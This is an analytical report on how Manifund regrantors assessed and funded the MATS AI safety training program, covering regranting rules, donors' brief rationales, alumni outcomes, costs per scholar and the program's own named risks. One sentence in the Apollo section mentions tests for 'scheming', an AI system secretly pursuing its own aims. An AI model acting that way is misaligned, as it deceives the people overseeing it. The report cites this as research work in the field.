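# How Manifund regrantors assessed the MATS program's funding request

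## The funding request and how regranting works

MATS is a training program for researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. In late 2023 Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, posted a request for up to $1 million on Manifund, a US nonprofit whose website hosts public funding requests and takes donations for them. By June 2025 the request had raised about $290,000, according to the project listing in Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*. Tristan Hume, who works at the AI company Anthropic, directed more than half of that, $150,000, in a single decision.

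Hume was a regrantor, which means Manifund gave him a budget to grant at his own discretion and expected him to explain his choices publicly. The comments under Kidd's request contain very little expert opinion on MATS. Two regrantors assessed the program there, in about 150 words total: Hume and Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, another regrantor, also funded MATS in 2023, according to Manifund's review of that year, but the page now has no comments from him.

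### What MATS is

MATS first stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. "ML" is machine learning, and "alignment" is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security Research. The program pairs participants, called scholars, with established researchers, called mentors, and introduces the scholars to the AI safety research community in Berkeley, California. It lasts about ten weeks, and some scholars stay for a four-month extension.

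MATS mentors choose their own scholars. In MATS's Manifund application, Kidd explained that applicants answer difficult questions specific to each mentor, and that the program defers to the mentors' selection instead of admitting people first and matching them afterwards. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which explains his grant to a different research program, Kidd wrote that MATS selects people to fit established mentors' preferences rather than for their original research ideas. Its curriculum also leans toward scientific and engineering skills. Kidd calls most MATS scholars "Iterators", as opposed to "Connectors", who carry ideas between disciplines and look for gaps in the field.

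Besides mentorship, MATS provides scholars with a stipend, housing, an office, research coaching from its own staff, seminars and workshops. It also advertises the places, handles applications and logistics, and supports the scholars day to day, so that a busy mentor can supervise several at once. Kidd said the most recent cohort had 60 scholars and 15 mentors, up from 30 and 5, with a full-time staff of eight. MATS had run five cohorts in two years, counting two extension programs. He estimated that each scholar cost about $35,000, excluding staff time.

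The request was for general support: stipends, housing, office rent, food, computing, events, travel, contractors and payroll. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, had recently covered the organization's running costs for twelve months, but not the cost of another cohort. Kidd never closed the request. In his updates he raised money first for the winter 2023–24 program, then for summer 2024, the following winter, and summer 2025. People who gave at different times were therefore paying for different cohorts, though all their donations counted toward the same total.

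### How a regrant works

Manifund did not invent regranting. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the first large version in 2022 and distributed about $100 million that way in six months. FTX then collapsed, which left many applicants waiting a long time for money from the remaining funders, and Manifund saw an opening for something faster. When Manifund launched its own program in 2023, it described a sequence of this kind:

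1. A donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, the registered nonprofit behind the site, and divides it among regrantors of the donor's choosing.
2. A regrantor picks a person, project or organization to fund and writes an explanation. Alternatively, someone who needs money posts a project on the site, and regrantors and ordinary donors decide whether to back it.
3. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the nonprofit's mission.
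4. If they approve it, they credit the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

Manifund expected most regrants to begin with a conversation and to take less than two weeks from there.

The third step is light. Manifund's rules for the program let it veto any grant, but it promises to defer strongly to the regrantor's judgment. It rules out political campaigns but has no official restriction on causes. The regrantor decides whether a project deserves the money, and the written explanation matters so much because the process requires no committee memo or staff evaluation.

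At launch the program had about $2 million to distribute over six months. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million, and smaller grants came from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Fourteen regrantors received budgets of between $50,000 and $400,000. They were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, who were paid. The program has continued every year since, and by mid-2026 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

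One reader of the launch announcement, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, questioned leaving decisions to individuals. That fund averages its members' scores for each proposal. Manifund answered that teamwork takes time and that it would rather move quickly on small grants, perhaps those under $20,000. It agreed that voting made sense above some threshold, for example $100,000. Hume's grant to MATS was $150,000, but the regranting program had no such vote.

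Kidd submitted the request through Manifund's open call, which lets anyone post a project and drew about 150 projects in 2023. Manifund had hoped the open call would give regrantors ideas, but found that they generally preferred to fund projects they had started themselves. MATS was an exception, having raised $190,000 from two regrantors and six other donors by the end of that year.

Kidd was a regrantor by then. Manifund had added him in the summer of 2023 because, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, his work at MATS kept him in touch with promising people and projects. The rules allow regrantors to fund their own projects, subject to closer scrutiny. Kidd has made dozens of grants since, and his public list includes none to MATS.

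### What a written explanation usually contains

Manifund offers regrantors a template with four headings: the main points in favor of the grant, the donor's main reservations, the process for deciding the amount, and conflicts of interest. Under the last heading, Manifund asks regrantors to disclose any romantic, professional, financial, housemate or family relationship with the recipient.

Marcus Abramovitch, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and was one of the original regrantors, filled it in for a $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. In favor of the grant, he wrote that Bloom helped maintain TransformerLens, a widely used software package for examining the inside of language models, taught on a training course called ARENA, and had published two very good posts. He added that Bloom was Nanda's top choice among the applicants to a shared funding round. Abramovitch wondered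 whether Bloom, who might be young, would do better on an established team with more mentorship. He thought the project deserved at least $110,000 in total, but $25,000 was already half of his budget. He reported no conflicts of interest. A few months later, he wrote that Bloom was making good progress and sending monthly updates, and he rated the grant ten out of ten.

The headings can prompt donors to mention things they might otherwise leave out. When Abramovitch gave $10,000 to a project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains, he admitted under "reservations" that he was not equipped to judge the underlying theory. Under "conflicts" he disclosed that he might hire one of the team as a consultant. The answers can also be short. In a comment on another researcher's project, Manifund regrantor Hubinger covered all four headings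 in a few sentences, including a warning that unsupervised alignment research has a weak track record.

Hume's comment on MATS has none of the headings. Its three sentences, sixty words in all, praise the people in the program and give one example of a successful alumnus. He mentioned no reservations, did not explain why the figure was $150,000, and did not address conflicts of interest. Nanda's comment, also three sentences long, discloses that he was a MATS mentor and gives a reason for the size of his gift, which was $50. He made it in 2024 during EA Community Choice, a round in which many small donations influenced how a matching fund was distributed, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done with a regranting budget.

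Manifund encourages regrantors to write comments but does not require them to use the template, so Hume broke no rule. Abramovitch himself sometimes skipped it, as when he gave $5,000 to a documentary film and explained the grant in three sentences. The MATS case is unusual because the explanation was so short for such a large sum. By 2025 Manifund was telling prospective donors that its regrants came with more detail than those of any other AI safety grantmaker, and the largest grant to MATS came with much less detail than that claim suggests.

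Manifund's review of 2023 suggests a likely cause. The anonymous donor had picked the regrantors with the largest budgets for their credentials and judgment, but they were busy, and $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. They made fewer grants than the regrantors with small budgets and discussed them less with colleagues. Hubinger, who made nine grants, was the notable exception. Hume left his reasoning about MATS mostly unwritten, but that doesn't show he thought carelessly about it, since he had visited the program and may have known it well.

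### The project page as a record

Kidd's request is still online, but someone has edited it since the first donors read it. It now uses the program's newer name, Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, although Manifund was still calling the program SERI MATS in 2023. The title also seems to have changed, from "MATS Funding" in Manifund's 2023 review to "MATS Program" in later listings. The page has no version history to show what else changed. This matters most for the long list of successes, which names alumni's employers, organizations they founded and papers they worked on, because some of these may date from after Hume's decision. The figures for the size of the "most recent" cohort may also date from after it. The premortem, the part of a Manifund application that sets out how the project might fail, may have changed too.

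Dates are approximate because the site labels comments and donations by age ("almost 2 years ago") instead of calendar date. Hume's comment must be from 2023 or the very start of 2024, because Manifund quoted it in full in its review of 2023, but the exact day is unknown. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page gives exact dates for some payments from Manifund, starting on November 29, 2024, but it covers only the period since MATS became an independent charity. Before 2024, another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), held MATS's funds, and the page does not list the earlier and larger Manifund payouts.

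Some comments are probably missing too. The June 2025 listing shows two unlabeled numbers next to the MATS project, 23 and 20, and the second appears to be a count of comments. A year later the page showed fifteen. Five of those are Kidd's own updates, and another six are a practical exchange about tax-deductible giving and a note on survey participants who chose to donate to MATS, with a reply. The page lists the newest comments first and ends with Hume's, so any that dropped off the end would be older than his and would date from the first weeks of the appeal. Moderators may also have deleted some, as they do on the site. The missing comments can no longer be read there, and they could have included an explanation from Hubinger. Manifund's review is slight evidence against this. In the review, written when the page was new, Manifund quoted Hume's reasons at length but only guessed at Hubinger's,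 suggesting that both men were willing to pay for the talent MATS brought to their company and their field.

The total on the page is also incomplete because some support never passed through Manifund. One commenter, Craig Falls, asked how to give from a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants. Before Manifund's co-founder Austin Chen could explain how to route the money through the site, Falls worked out that he could send it to BERI and mention MATS. Kidd also told Manifund that someone had contacted him about funding the program after seeing the post, but neither sum is public.

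Regrantors also supported MATS scholars through other requests. The largest such grant in 2023 was $400,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, for computing and other costs on projects that Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, was supervising with MATS scholars. Aschenbrenner explained this grant at more length than Hume explained his. He thought the scholars were probably quite junior, so much of the benefit might come from what they learned, and he put a lot of weight on Perez's enthusiasm for the work. The grant has a separate project page with its own comments and is not part of the $290,000.

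## What regrantors and donors said about MATS's record

The donors who praised MATS under Kidd's request claimed that able people attend, that the program improves them or introduces them to useful colleagues, and that their later work matters. The second claim is the hardest to support, because visitors would still be impressed and alumni would still get good jobs if MATS merely gathered people who would have done the same work anyway.

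### Tristan Hume's example

Hume works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, according to Manifund's list of regrantors. In his comment on MATS's request, he wrote that "lots of impressive people have gotten into and connected through their program" and that the people he met on visits impressed him too. His comment is mostly about who attends. The word "connected" suggests that MATS also introduced people to one another, but he didn't say who met whom or what came of it.

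As his one example, Hume wrote that Marius Hobbhahn did interpretability research at MATS that helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team, and then co-founded Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Hume was well placed to know about the research because it built on *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), which he co-authored, and on an earlier paper from the same team. The 2023 paper studied how small neural networks shift from memorizing their training examples to learning general features.

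In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Hobbhahn reproduced some of the Anthropic results and found the same pattern in simplified versions of three parts of a language model. In this pattern, called "double descent", the network's error on new data rises during the transition from memorizing to generalizing, then falls again. Chris Olah, a senior author of the Anthropic paper, gave him feedback and suggested one of the experiments.

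Hume did not say which finding influenced the strategy or what his team did differently as a result. In his reasons for funding Apollo, which Manifund published a few months earlier, he credited Hobbhahn and Hobbhahn's colleague Lee Sharkey with contributing significantly to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning, a method for separating a model's internal activity into interpretable features. He did not mention MATS there. The two accounts are compatible, but an outsider can't use them to trace a decision at Anthropic to a MATS project.

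### Neel Nanda and the other commenters

Nanda was the only commenter to compare MATS explicitly with what would have happened without it. He wrote that he had mentored "many more people than I would have done on my own" and believed this had significantly magnified his impact and theirs. He also praised his scholars' work and said several had gone on to very high-impact roles, though he named none of them.

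The claim about mentoring concerns his own time, which he knows better than anyone, and it fits the support MATS gives its mentors. It doesn't show what he would otherwise have done with those hours. In the winter 2023–24 program, about three-quarters of the mentors who answered a survey said mentoring took time from their own projects.

His other grants are more informative than his token gift to MATS. Manifund lists $16,047 from him in 2024 to pay for four MATS scholars' computing, and $19,200 in 2026 for a project from his own MATS group. He was willing to give substantial sums to particular scholars, but that doesn't show he would back the program as a whole.

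Michaël Trazzi, who makes films and podcasts about AI, wrote as a donor, not a regrantor. He said that many people he regularly deals with had done MATS and gotten a lot of value from it. This is secondhand evidence that the program helps its scholars, and he gave no examples. His regular contacts are also less likely to include people who tried MATS and then left AI safety. In his replies about payments, Austin Chen didn't assess the program.

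### Selection or effect

Kidd reported 1,220 applicants for MATS's summer 2024 program and expected to accept 3 to 5 percent of them. People chosen this selectively tend to do well afterwards, whether or not the program helps them. Hobbhahn, for example, had already worked toward a PhD in machine learning and done independent alignment research.

Joseph Bloom's career shows how hard it is to divide credit between MATS and Manifund. He was one of Nanda's MATS scholars in winter 2023–24 and now leads work on model transparency at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so he fits Nanda's description of a scholar who went on to a high-impact role. MATS prints his endorsement on its homepage. But he was already working on TransformerLens and had Abramovitch's grant before he joined MATS, and Manifund counts his career among its regranting successes. Both organizations probably helped him,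 so a donor who credits each with his whole career counts it twice.

Good selection is valuable in itself, but much less so if mentors and employers would have found these people anyway.

MATS's admissions data offer limited evidence of how much selection explains scholars' later publications. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the reviewers' score for an applicant's earlier publications was the strongest single predictor of later ones in the two cohorts that had such a score. Of the summer 2024 scholars, 31 of the 33 who continued into the extension later published something, compared with 26 of the 42 who stopped after the main program. The gap could be due to how MATS chooses who continues or to the extra time and support the extension gives them.

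MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained only 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three later cohorts, each with between 55 and 67 people in the analysis. This is weak evidence that the program improves people, or that what happens during it matters more than who gets in, because everyone in the analysis had already been admitted and the unexplained variation includes luck with projects, fit between mentor and scholar, and inconsistency in the ratings.

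### Apollo and Timaeus

Hobbhahn has since made a stronger claim than Hume did. "Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without MATS," he says on MATS's homepage. He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that at MATS they could learn what others were working on, get to know them and watch their research progress without committing to anything. His explanation supports Hume's remark about people connecting through the program, and is more about introductions than training.

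As Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn knows how Apollo began, but not whether he would have found these or other co-founders another way. MATS also uses his statement to attract applicants. An anonymous respondent to its 2024 alumni survey made nearly the same claim about Apollo, but that person may have been Hobbhahn, so the response shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Apollo's later record supports Hume's view that Hobbhahn's work would matter. Manifund reports that Apollo grew from eight people at its launch in May 2023 to about forty, built the first empirical tests for "scheming" (an AI system secretly pursuing its own aims), and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. MATS was one of several contributors to this record. Apollo had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund before Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch added $335,000.

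The research organization Timaeus is a second case, though neither Hume nor Nanda mentioned it. Its director, Jesse Hoogland, attended the same winter program as Hobbhahn and had the same mentor, Hubinger. Hoogland calls MATS the inflection point that set him up to become a technical AI safety researcher. While there he became interested in how AI systems develop during training, and he later helped organize two conferences that led to the developmental interpretability agenda. Hubinger, Kidd and two other regrantors then gave the project $143,200. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson describes this as Timaeus's first funding.

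Timaeus later merged with an organization called Resolution and secured $160 million from Coefficient Giving, that funder's largest AI safety grant. The grant shows the funder's confidence but isn't yet evidence of research results. Coefficient Giving is also MATS's main funder, so its opinion of a MATS alumnus's organization isn't fully independent.

It is impressive that one mentor's group produced two such organizations in one winter, but two is a very small sample for predicting what other mentors' scholars will do.

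### What alumni and mentors report

In an appeal for MATS's 2026 programs, Kidd wrote that 80 percent of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded organizations or teams in the field. He did not explain how he arrived at either number.

The best-documented survey is older and smaller. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programs, a response rate of 46 percent. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in AI alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78 percent is close to Kidd's figure, but the true share could be anywhere from about 36 to 90 percent, depending on how many of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment. It is probably well inside that range and most likely below 78 percent, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in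 its surveys.

In the survey, 63 percent of respondents said they had met a research collaborator at MATS. Of those reporting on publications, 78 percent said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure includes people who said only "possibly", and the most common kind of publication was a post on the online forum LessWrong. Only 10 percent said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months. A few respondents were critical. One thought they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, and another said the experience made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and slowed their involvement.

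MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses, a little over a quarter of the 446 alumni Kidd counted in his appeal. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. The job figures also look unreliable, because they show 83 to 100 percent of each cohort at AI safety organizations and 50 to 100 percent of the same people at leading AI companies. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. The most common was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions. A stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference had 75 mentions combined, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from being known and vouched for.

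Mentors' ratings are also high. MATS reported that after the summer 2023 program, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the scholar's research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94 percent of scholars, and at 9 or 10 for 46 percent. In the following winter's program, which Hume's money helped pay for, the average on a similar question was 8.1. Mentors also thought that 43 of the 56 scholars they evaluated could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that nine could found a new AI safety organization.

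These are forecasts and impressions from people who chose the scholars themselves. MATS (2026) found that in ratings from several later cohorts, scores for supposedly separate qualities, such as technical skill and knowledge of AI safety, mostly rose and fell together. A single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the variation. The ratings are good evidence that mentors thought well of their scholars, as Hume and Nanda also reported, but don't measure how much the scholars improved.

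### Kidd's account of the alternative

Kidd thinks donors should compare MATS with a world without such programs. In that world, he argued in a reply to the research consultancy Arb, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while organizations would still struggle to grow even with extra money. He wrote that training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors, so he puts more emphasis on speeding up people who are already heading into the field than on converting newcomers.

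Scholars' own answers fit this. Asked what they might have done in the summer of 2023 without MATS, 50 percent said independent research, 46 percent independent study and 41 percent a job at a technology company (they could choose more than one). So for many of them, MATS changed the conditions of their research more than whether they did it. Kidd's comparison is fair for scholars who had no other way to find a mentor, but it overstates MATS's effect on those who had offers from similar programs or whose mentors would have taught in one.

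Kidd also wrote that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find better options, which makes them the natural comparison group for alumni. If similar applicants who narrowly missed a place did nearly as well, most of the alumni's success would be due to selection. However, MATS's publication analysis follows only people the program admitted. In another exchange, Kidd laid out the case for assigning places at random among applicants, which would properly separate the program's effect from selection, but he treated the idea as a hypothetical.

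He has said that independent analysis would be better than MATS's own or a funder's, and that he would pay for an AI safety equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell if he didn't have a conflict of interest. He doubts general evaluation skill would be enough. The most important benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed directly in the near term, and the available substitute measures may be misleading. Evaluators could still track what rejected applicants go on to do.

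### Ties between the donors and MATS

The people who knew MATS best also stood to gain from it. Anthropic hires MATS alumni, and Hume's team there used a scholar's research. Hume's one example of MATS's success was Apollo, which he had already helped fund. Nanda got research help and more students than he could have managed alone. Hubinger mentored Hobbhahn and Hoogland, then helped fund Apollo, Timaeus and MATS.

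Their testimony may still be true. Someone outside Anthropic couldn't have known that Hobbhahn's work affected its strategy, and only a mentor could say how many more people MATS allowed him to supervise. Mentors and employers also have reasons to be demanding, because a weak scholar takes up a mentor's time every week and a bad hire does a company far more harm. Their interests matter most where the praise is general and nobody can check it. Nanda disclosed his tie, but Hume didn't mention his grant to Apollo, which Manifund had already published.

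Kidd's profile lists no donations to MATS, but it does list $20,000 to the project that became Timaeus, $8,000 to Athena and $5,000 to Cadenza Labs, all of which MATS says its alumni founded. These may have been good grants on their merits, but any success these organizations have also strengthens MATS's case to donors. Hobbhahn and another alumnus, Thomas Larsen, have since become regrantors too, and Manifund lists no grant from either to MATS in its 2025 cycle.

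## What the donations paid for and the cost per scholar

According to the transactions on Kidd's Manifund profile, the MATS request received 43 donations totaling $290,323. Kidd withdrew all of it in six batches, each equal to the donations received since the previous withdrawal.

| Approximate date | Gifts | Total | Largest gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2024 | 9 | $190,178 | $150,000 |
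| First half of 2024 | 2 | $81,040 | $80,000 |
| Mid to late 2024 | 26 | $8,365 | $2,000 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Late 2024 to early 2026 | 5 | $740 | $200 |

Two gifts, of $150,000 and $80,000, made up 79 percent of the total. The other 41 gifts came to about $60,000, and the median gift was $140.

### Who gave the money

Hume's $150,000 was the third gift to arrive, after two that totaled $800. Hubinger's gift was also in the first batch, but Manifund didn't publish the amount. Two of the early gifts were for $17,533 and $14,000, and at least one of them probably came from a regrantor, most likely Hubinger. According to Manifund's list of the top individual donors of 2023, only two individuals gave $14,000 or more through the site that year. One put his whole $25,000 into Joseph Bloom's research, and the other gave $20,000 in total, which isn't enough to cover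 both gifts. The better guess for Hubinger's gift is $17,533, because it looks like the remainder of a budget and Manifund reported that he used up his budget in the last weeks of the year.

The $80,000 is harder to trace. Kidd's profile does not list MATS's donors, and none of the comments under the request mentions a gift of that size. A $250,000 deposit appears just before it on the profile, but that money went into Kidd's own account, and he has made no grant to MATS. There is no evidence that the gift came from Craig Falls, who had asked about donor-advised funds a little earlier. The $80,000 could have been a regrant, in which case regrantors supplied at least 84 percent of everything MATS raised on the site, or a private donation, in which case their share could be as low as 56 percent.

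The $1,040 that arrived with the $80,000 matches a comment by Philip Gubbins on MATS's request. He wrote that 26 people had answered a survey by the company AE Studio and chosen to send $40 each to MATS. Most of the 26 gifts in the next batch date from around the time of EA Community Choice. Eight of them were for exactly $50, so Nanda's can't be identified. Manifund lists no regrants to MATS from April 2025 to June 2026, and the last few gifts were probably private.

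### What one more scholar cost

Kidd has given five figures for the cost of a scholar, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Program | Cost per scholar | How Kidd described it |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified (application) | About $35,000 | One scholar for the entire program, excluding staff time |
| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | Each additional scholar, worked out afterward |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | Each marginal scholar, estimated beforehand |
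| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | Each additional scholar, estimated beforehand |
| 2026 | $40,800 | Each additional fellow |

The application's figure appears to be an average, meaning total spending divided by the number of scholars. The others are marginal costs, meaning the cost of adding one more scholar to a program that is already going ahead. Marginal cost is usually lower because some expenses barely change with cohort size. MATS has to organize a seminar series and run admissions whether it hosts 50 scholars or 60, but each additional scholar needs a stipend and housing.

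Marginal cost is the more useful of the two for someone giving through Manifund, provided the program would have run without the gift. It almost certainly would have. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program (November 2023)* records a $732,631 award for MATS from Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving. That was nearly four times the first batch from Manifund.

Kidd told donors that their money had supported 8.5 additional scholars in the winter 2023–24 program. He almost certainly got this number by dividing the first batch of donations, $190,178, by $22,400 per scholar, which gives 8.49. The figure includes half a scholar because it converts money into scholars, and Kidd hasn't said which people MATS would otherwise have turned away. At the same price, Hume's grant alone paid for 6.7 scholars, or about a ninth of a cohort of 60.

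By late 2024, Kidd was crediting Manifund donors with about 11 additional scholars in total. If the $81,040 went to the summer 2024 program at $24,400 per scholar, it paid for another 3.3 scholars, bringing the total to nearly 12. Dividing the first two batches together by $24,400 gives 11.1, so he may have applied the newer cost per scholar to all the money. The discrepancy is less than one scholar and doesn't affect any conclusion.

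The gap between $35,000 and $22,400 is harder to explain. Staff salaries can't explain it, because the application had already excluded staff time. The larger figure may include a share of the office and events, or the four-month extension. It may also come from a later edit of the application. Kidd did not break down either number.

Kidd didn't explain the later increase either. In his appeal for summer 2025, he offered to include additional scholars at $35,000 each, 43 percent more than the marginal price he had quoted for the previous summer. By his 2026 appeal the price was $40,800, which is 82 percent above what he reported for winter 2023–24. MATS may have raised stipends, provided more to each scholar, or counted costs it used to leave out. A donor would want to know which, to tell whether the higher price buys a better program.

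Even the latest figure is probably well below the full average cost. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $23,648,000 for MATS over two years in May 2025. The entry reproduces the funder's description but is marked as having failed a source check. MATS now hosts about 100 fellows twice a year. If it spends the grant on four cohorts of that size, the grant alone comes to about $59,000 per fellow, including spending on staff and growth.

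Research costs may be on top of Kidd's cost per scholar. Open Philanthropy made separate grants totaling $2,321,550 for the research projects of the winter 2024–25 cohort, which would add about $23,000 per scholar if spread over 100 scholars. Kidd never said how much computing his figure covers.

### What one more scholar is worth

A low marginal cost is good value only if the additional scholar is nearly as good as the others. Donors and MATS staff have argued publicly about this, though not under Kidd's request.

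In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare the value of different things a donor might buy. His unit was one extra technical researcher graduating from a program like MATS, "at the center, not the margin", meaning a typical graduate rather than the last one admitted. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that the median of 50 usable responses equated the value of such a researcher with that of $125,000 given to a capable grantmaker. Answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

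One commenter, who appeared to work at MATS, said that Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 was four to five times the actual cost of adding someone to a cohort. Another objected that the marginal graduate is worse than the median one, because MATS would presumably drop its weakest scholars first if it had to shrink. The same commenter added that most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours reading or taking part in other programs, which someone also had to pay for.

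The first commenter accepted that quality falls somewhat as a cohort grows, but thought the effect was too small to change the comparison. Mentors pick their own scholars, so there is no single ranked list and they seldom compete for the same applicants. An extra place often lets MATS take on a mentor it would otherwise have left out. The commenter also said that the latest cohort was the largest yet and, according to mentors, the most skilled.

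The point about mentors is good, because a new mentor's first choice may be better than an existing mentor's fourth. But if the money only gives an existing mentor one more place, that place goes to someone the mentor had ranked lower. The improvement from one cohort to the next is weaker evidence. MATS was attracting more applicants as it grew, so the average quality of scholars could rise even while the last ones admitted remained well below it.

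By Alexander's figure for the value of a typical graduate, marginal scholars could be worth much less and still justify their cost. They had to be worth only 18 percent as much as a typical graduate at a cost of $22,400 each, or 33 percent at $40,800.

### A worked example

Neither Hume nor Nanda calculated what a donation to MATS would achieve per dollar, and Manifund hasn't either. Nanda considered whether MATS was a good fit for the funding round, but he didn't estimate the benefit of a larger gift. In *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, Manifund treated some early grants like investments and estimated that the money for Timaeus had multiplied 53 times and the money for Apollo about 10 times, but it gave no estimate for MATS. Those multiples depend on how much Timaeus and Apollo later raised.

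The following illustrative calculation estimates how many additional founders of AI safety organizations or teams the first $190,178 might have produced. No regrantor is known to have reasoned this way.

1. The money paid for 8.5 additional scholars, by Kidd's account.
2. If they founded organizations or teams at the 10 percent rate he reports for alumni, that would be 0.85 founders.
3. Marginal scholars may be weaker than typical ones, so suppose they are half as likely to found something. That leaves 0.43.
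4. Some founders would have started something without MATS. If half of them would have, the donations produced 0.21 additional founders.

Dividing $190,178 by the expected 0.21 additional founders gives roughly $900,000 per additional founder. This is an average over many similar gifts. If each of the 8.5 scholars independently had a 2.5 percent chance of becoming an additional founder, the donations had about a one-in-five chance of producing any.

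The two halvings are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. Without either, the cost falls to about $224,000 per founder, and with only one it is about $450,000. Someone more skeptical might assume that marginal scholars are a quarter as likely to found anything and that three-quarters of those who do would have done so anyway, which raises the cost to about $3.6 million. With the original halvings and the 2026 price of $40,800, the cost is $1.6 million.

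The founding rate is also uncertain. Kidd counts people who started teams inside existing organizations, and a new team may matter much less than a new organization like Apollo. Two alumni who start an organization together may also count as two founders, in which case the cost per organization is twice the cost per founder. But some alumni who haven't founded anything yet will do so later.

The example also treats the entire $190,178 as the cost of a fifth of a founder. It assigns no value to anything the other scholars did, such as publishing research, joining an existing team or helping a mentor finish a project. Most scholars never found an organization, so any benefit from funding them has to come in these other ways.

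Alexander's survey offers a crude way to include them. At $125,000 each, 8.5 typical graduates would be worth about $1.06 million. Halving that twice, for the same two reasons as before, leaves $266,000, 40 percent more than the donors paid. In 2026, a fellow costs $40,800, but the same assumptions give a value of only $31,250. With just one of the halvings, the value is $62,500, which is more than the cost. A donor considering MATS in 2026 therefore has to be more confident than a donor in 2023 had to be that the last fellows admitted are good and need the program.

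## Concerns about the program and about funding it this way

Nanda was the only regrantor to express a reservation in the comments on Kidd's request for MATS. He wrote that he wasn't giving more because MATS is "a large funding opportunity" and he didn't think the EA Community Choice funding round was well placed to fund it. Trazzi gave much the same reason for his own token gift. MATS itself wrote the longest list of risks, in its premortem. The sharpest criticism of the program comes from former scholars and other researchers, who wrote elsewhere and weren't discussing Manifund donations.

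Nanda was right about the size of the round. It was worth $200,000 in total, which would have paid for about eight marginal scholars at the summer 2024 price if no other project had received anything. His $50 donation doesn't show how he ranked MATS. Manifund lists $50 gifts from him to seven other projects in the round and a $100 gift to a co-working space in Berlin. *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice* suggested that donors reward projects for value they had already received, and Nanda's comment mostly describes what he got from being a mentor.

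A token gift still had some effect. Under the usual formula for quadratic funding, a project's share of the matching fund grows with the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts, so ten people giving $50 each count for ten times as much as one person giving $500.

### The risks MATS named itself

MATS began its premortem with the risk of choosing the wrong scholars, which would waste mentors' time and donors' money. Its answer was to let mentors choose the scholars, and to pick mentors with a record of high-quality research or strong endorsements from other alignment researchers. That moves much of the risk from the choice of scholars to the choice of mentors. In a retrospective on one of its programs, MATS explained that choosing mentors is hard because the value of each one depends on who the others are, so it can't simply rank the candidates and take the top ones.

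The selection risk was real in 2023. After that summer's program, MATS planned to filter applicants better for the winter 2023–24 program, which Hume's money helped pay for. Kidd wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that MATS had found it hard to select both mentors and applicants. MATS has had plenty of mentors to choose from since then. For winter 2024–25, 78 people applied to be mentors, and MATS recruited expert advisors to help choose among them.

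MATS also warned that some mentors are less engaged or less experienced. It limits how many scholars these mentors can take, unless the applicants seem especially self-directed, and its staff coach scholars and run workshops on research strategy, writing and tools. Coaching was fairly limited in summer 2023. According to MATS, 49 of the 60 scholars met a coach at least once, and those 49 averaged 3.4 hours of meetings over the whole program. On average, scholars reported gaining 22 productive hours and valued the coaching at $3,705, but the median value was only $750, so a minority found it very useful and most found it a modest help. A few hours of coaching can help a scholar who is stuck, but it isn't a substitute for an engaged mentor. MATS planned to have its coaches also help manage scholars' research from the following winter.

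Another risk was that the field would have too few jobs or too little money for everyone MATS trains. MATS replied that some alumni start organizations that hire others, and that it expected more funders and employers to enter the field. The forecast about funders was correct. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving donated $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and should donate about $1 billion in 2026, while Longview Philanthropy should increase its donations from $60 million to $350 million. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says the field now lacks good funding opportunities.

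MATS added that alumni who return to academia or industry still count as successes if they do more alignment-relevant work or gain skills for a later alignment job. This part of the reply is weaker because almost anyone who learns something at MATS might use it in an alignment job one day, so hardly any alumni would count as failures. Surveys suggest that most alumni stay in the field, but a donor would also want to know how many of those who leave come back.

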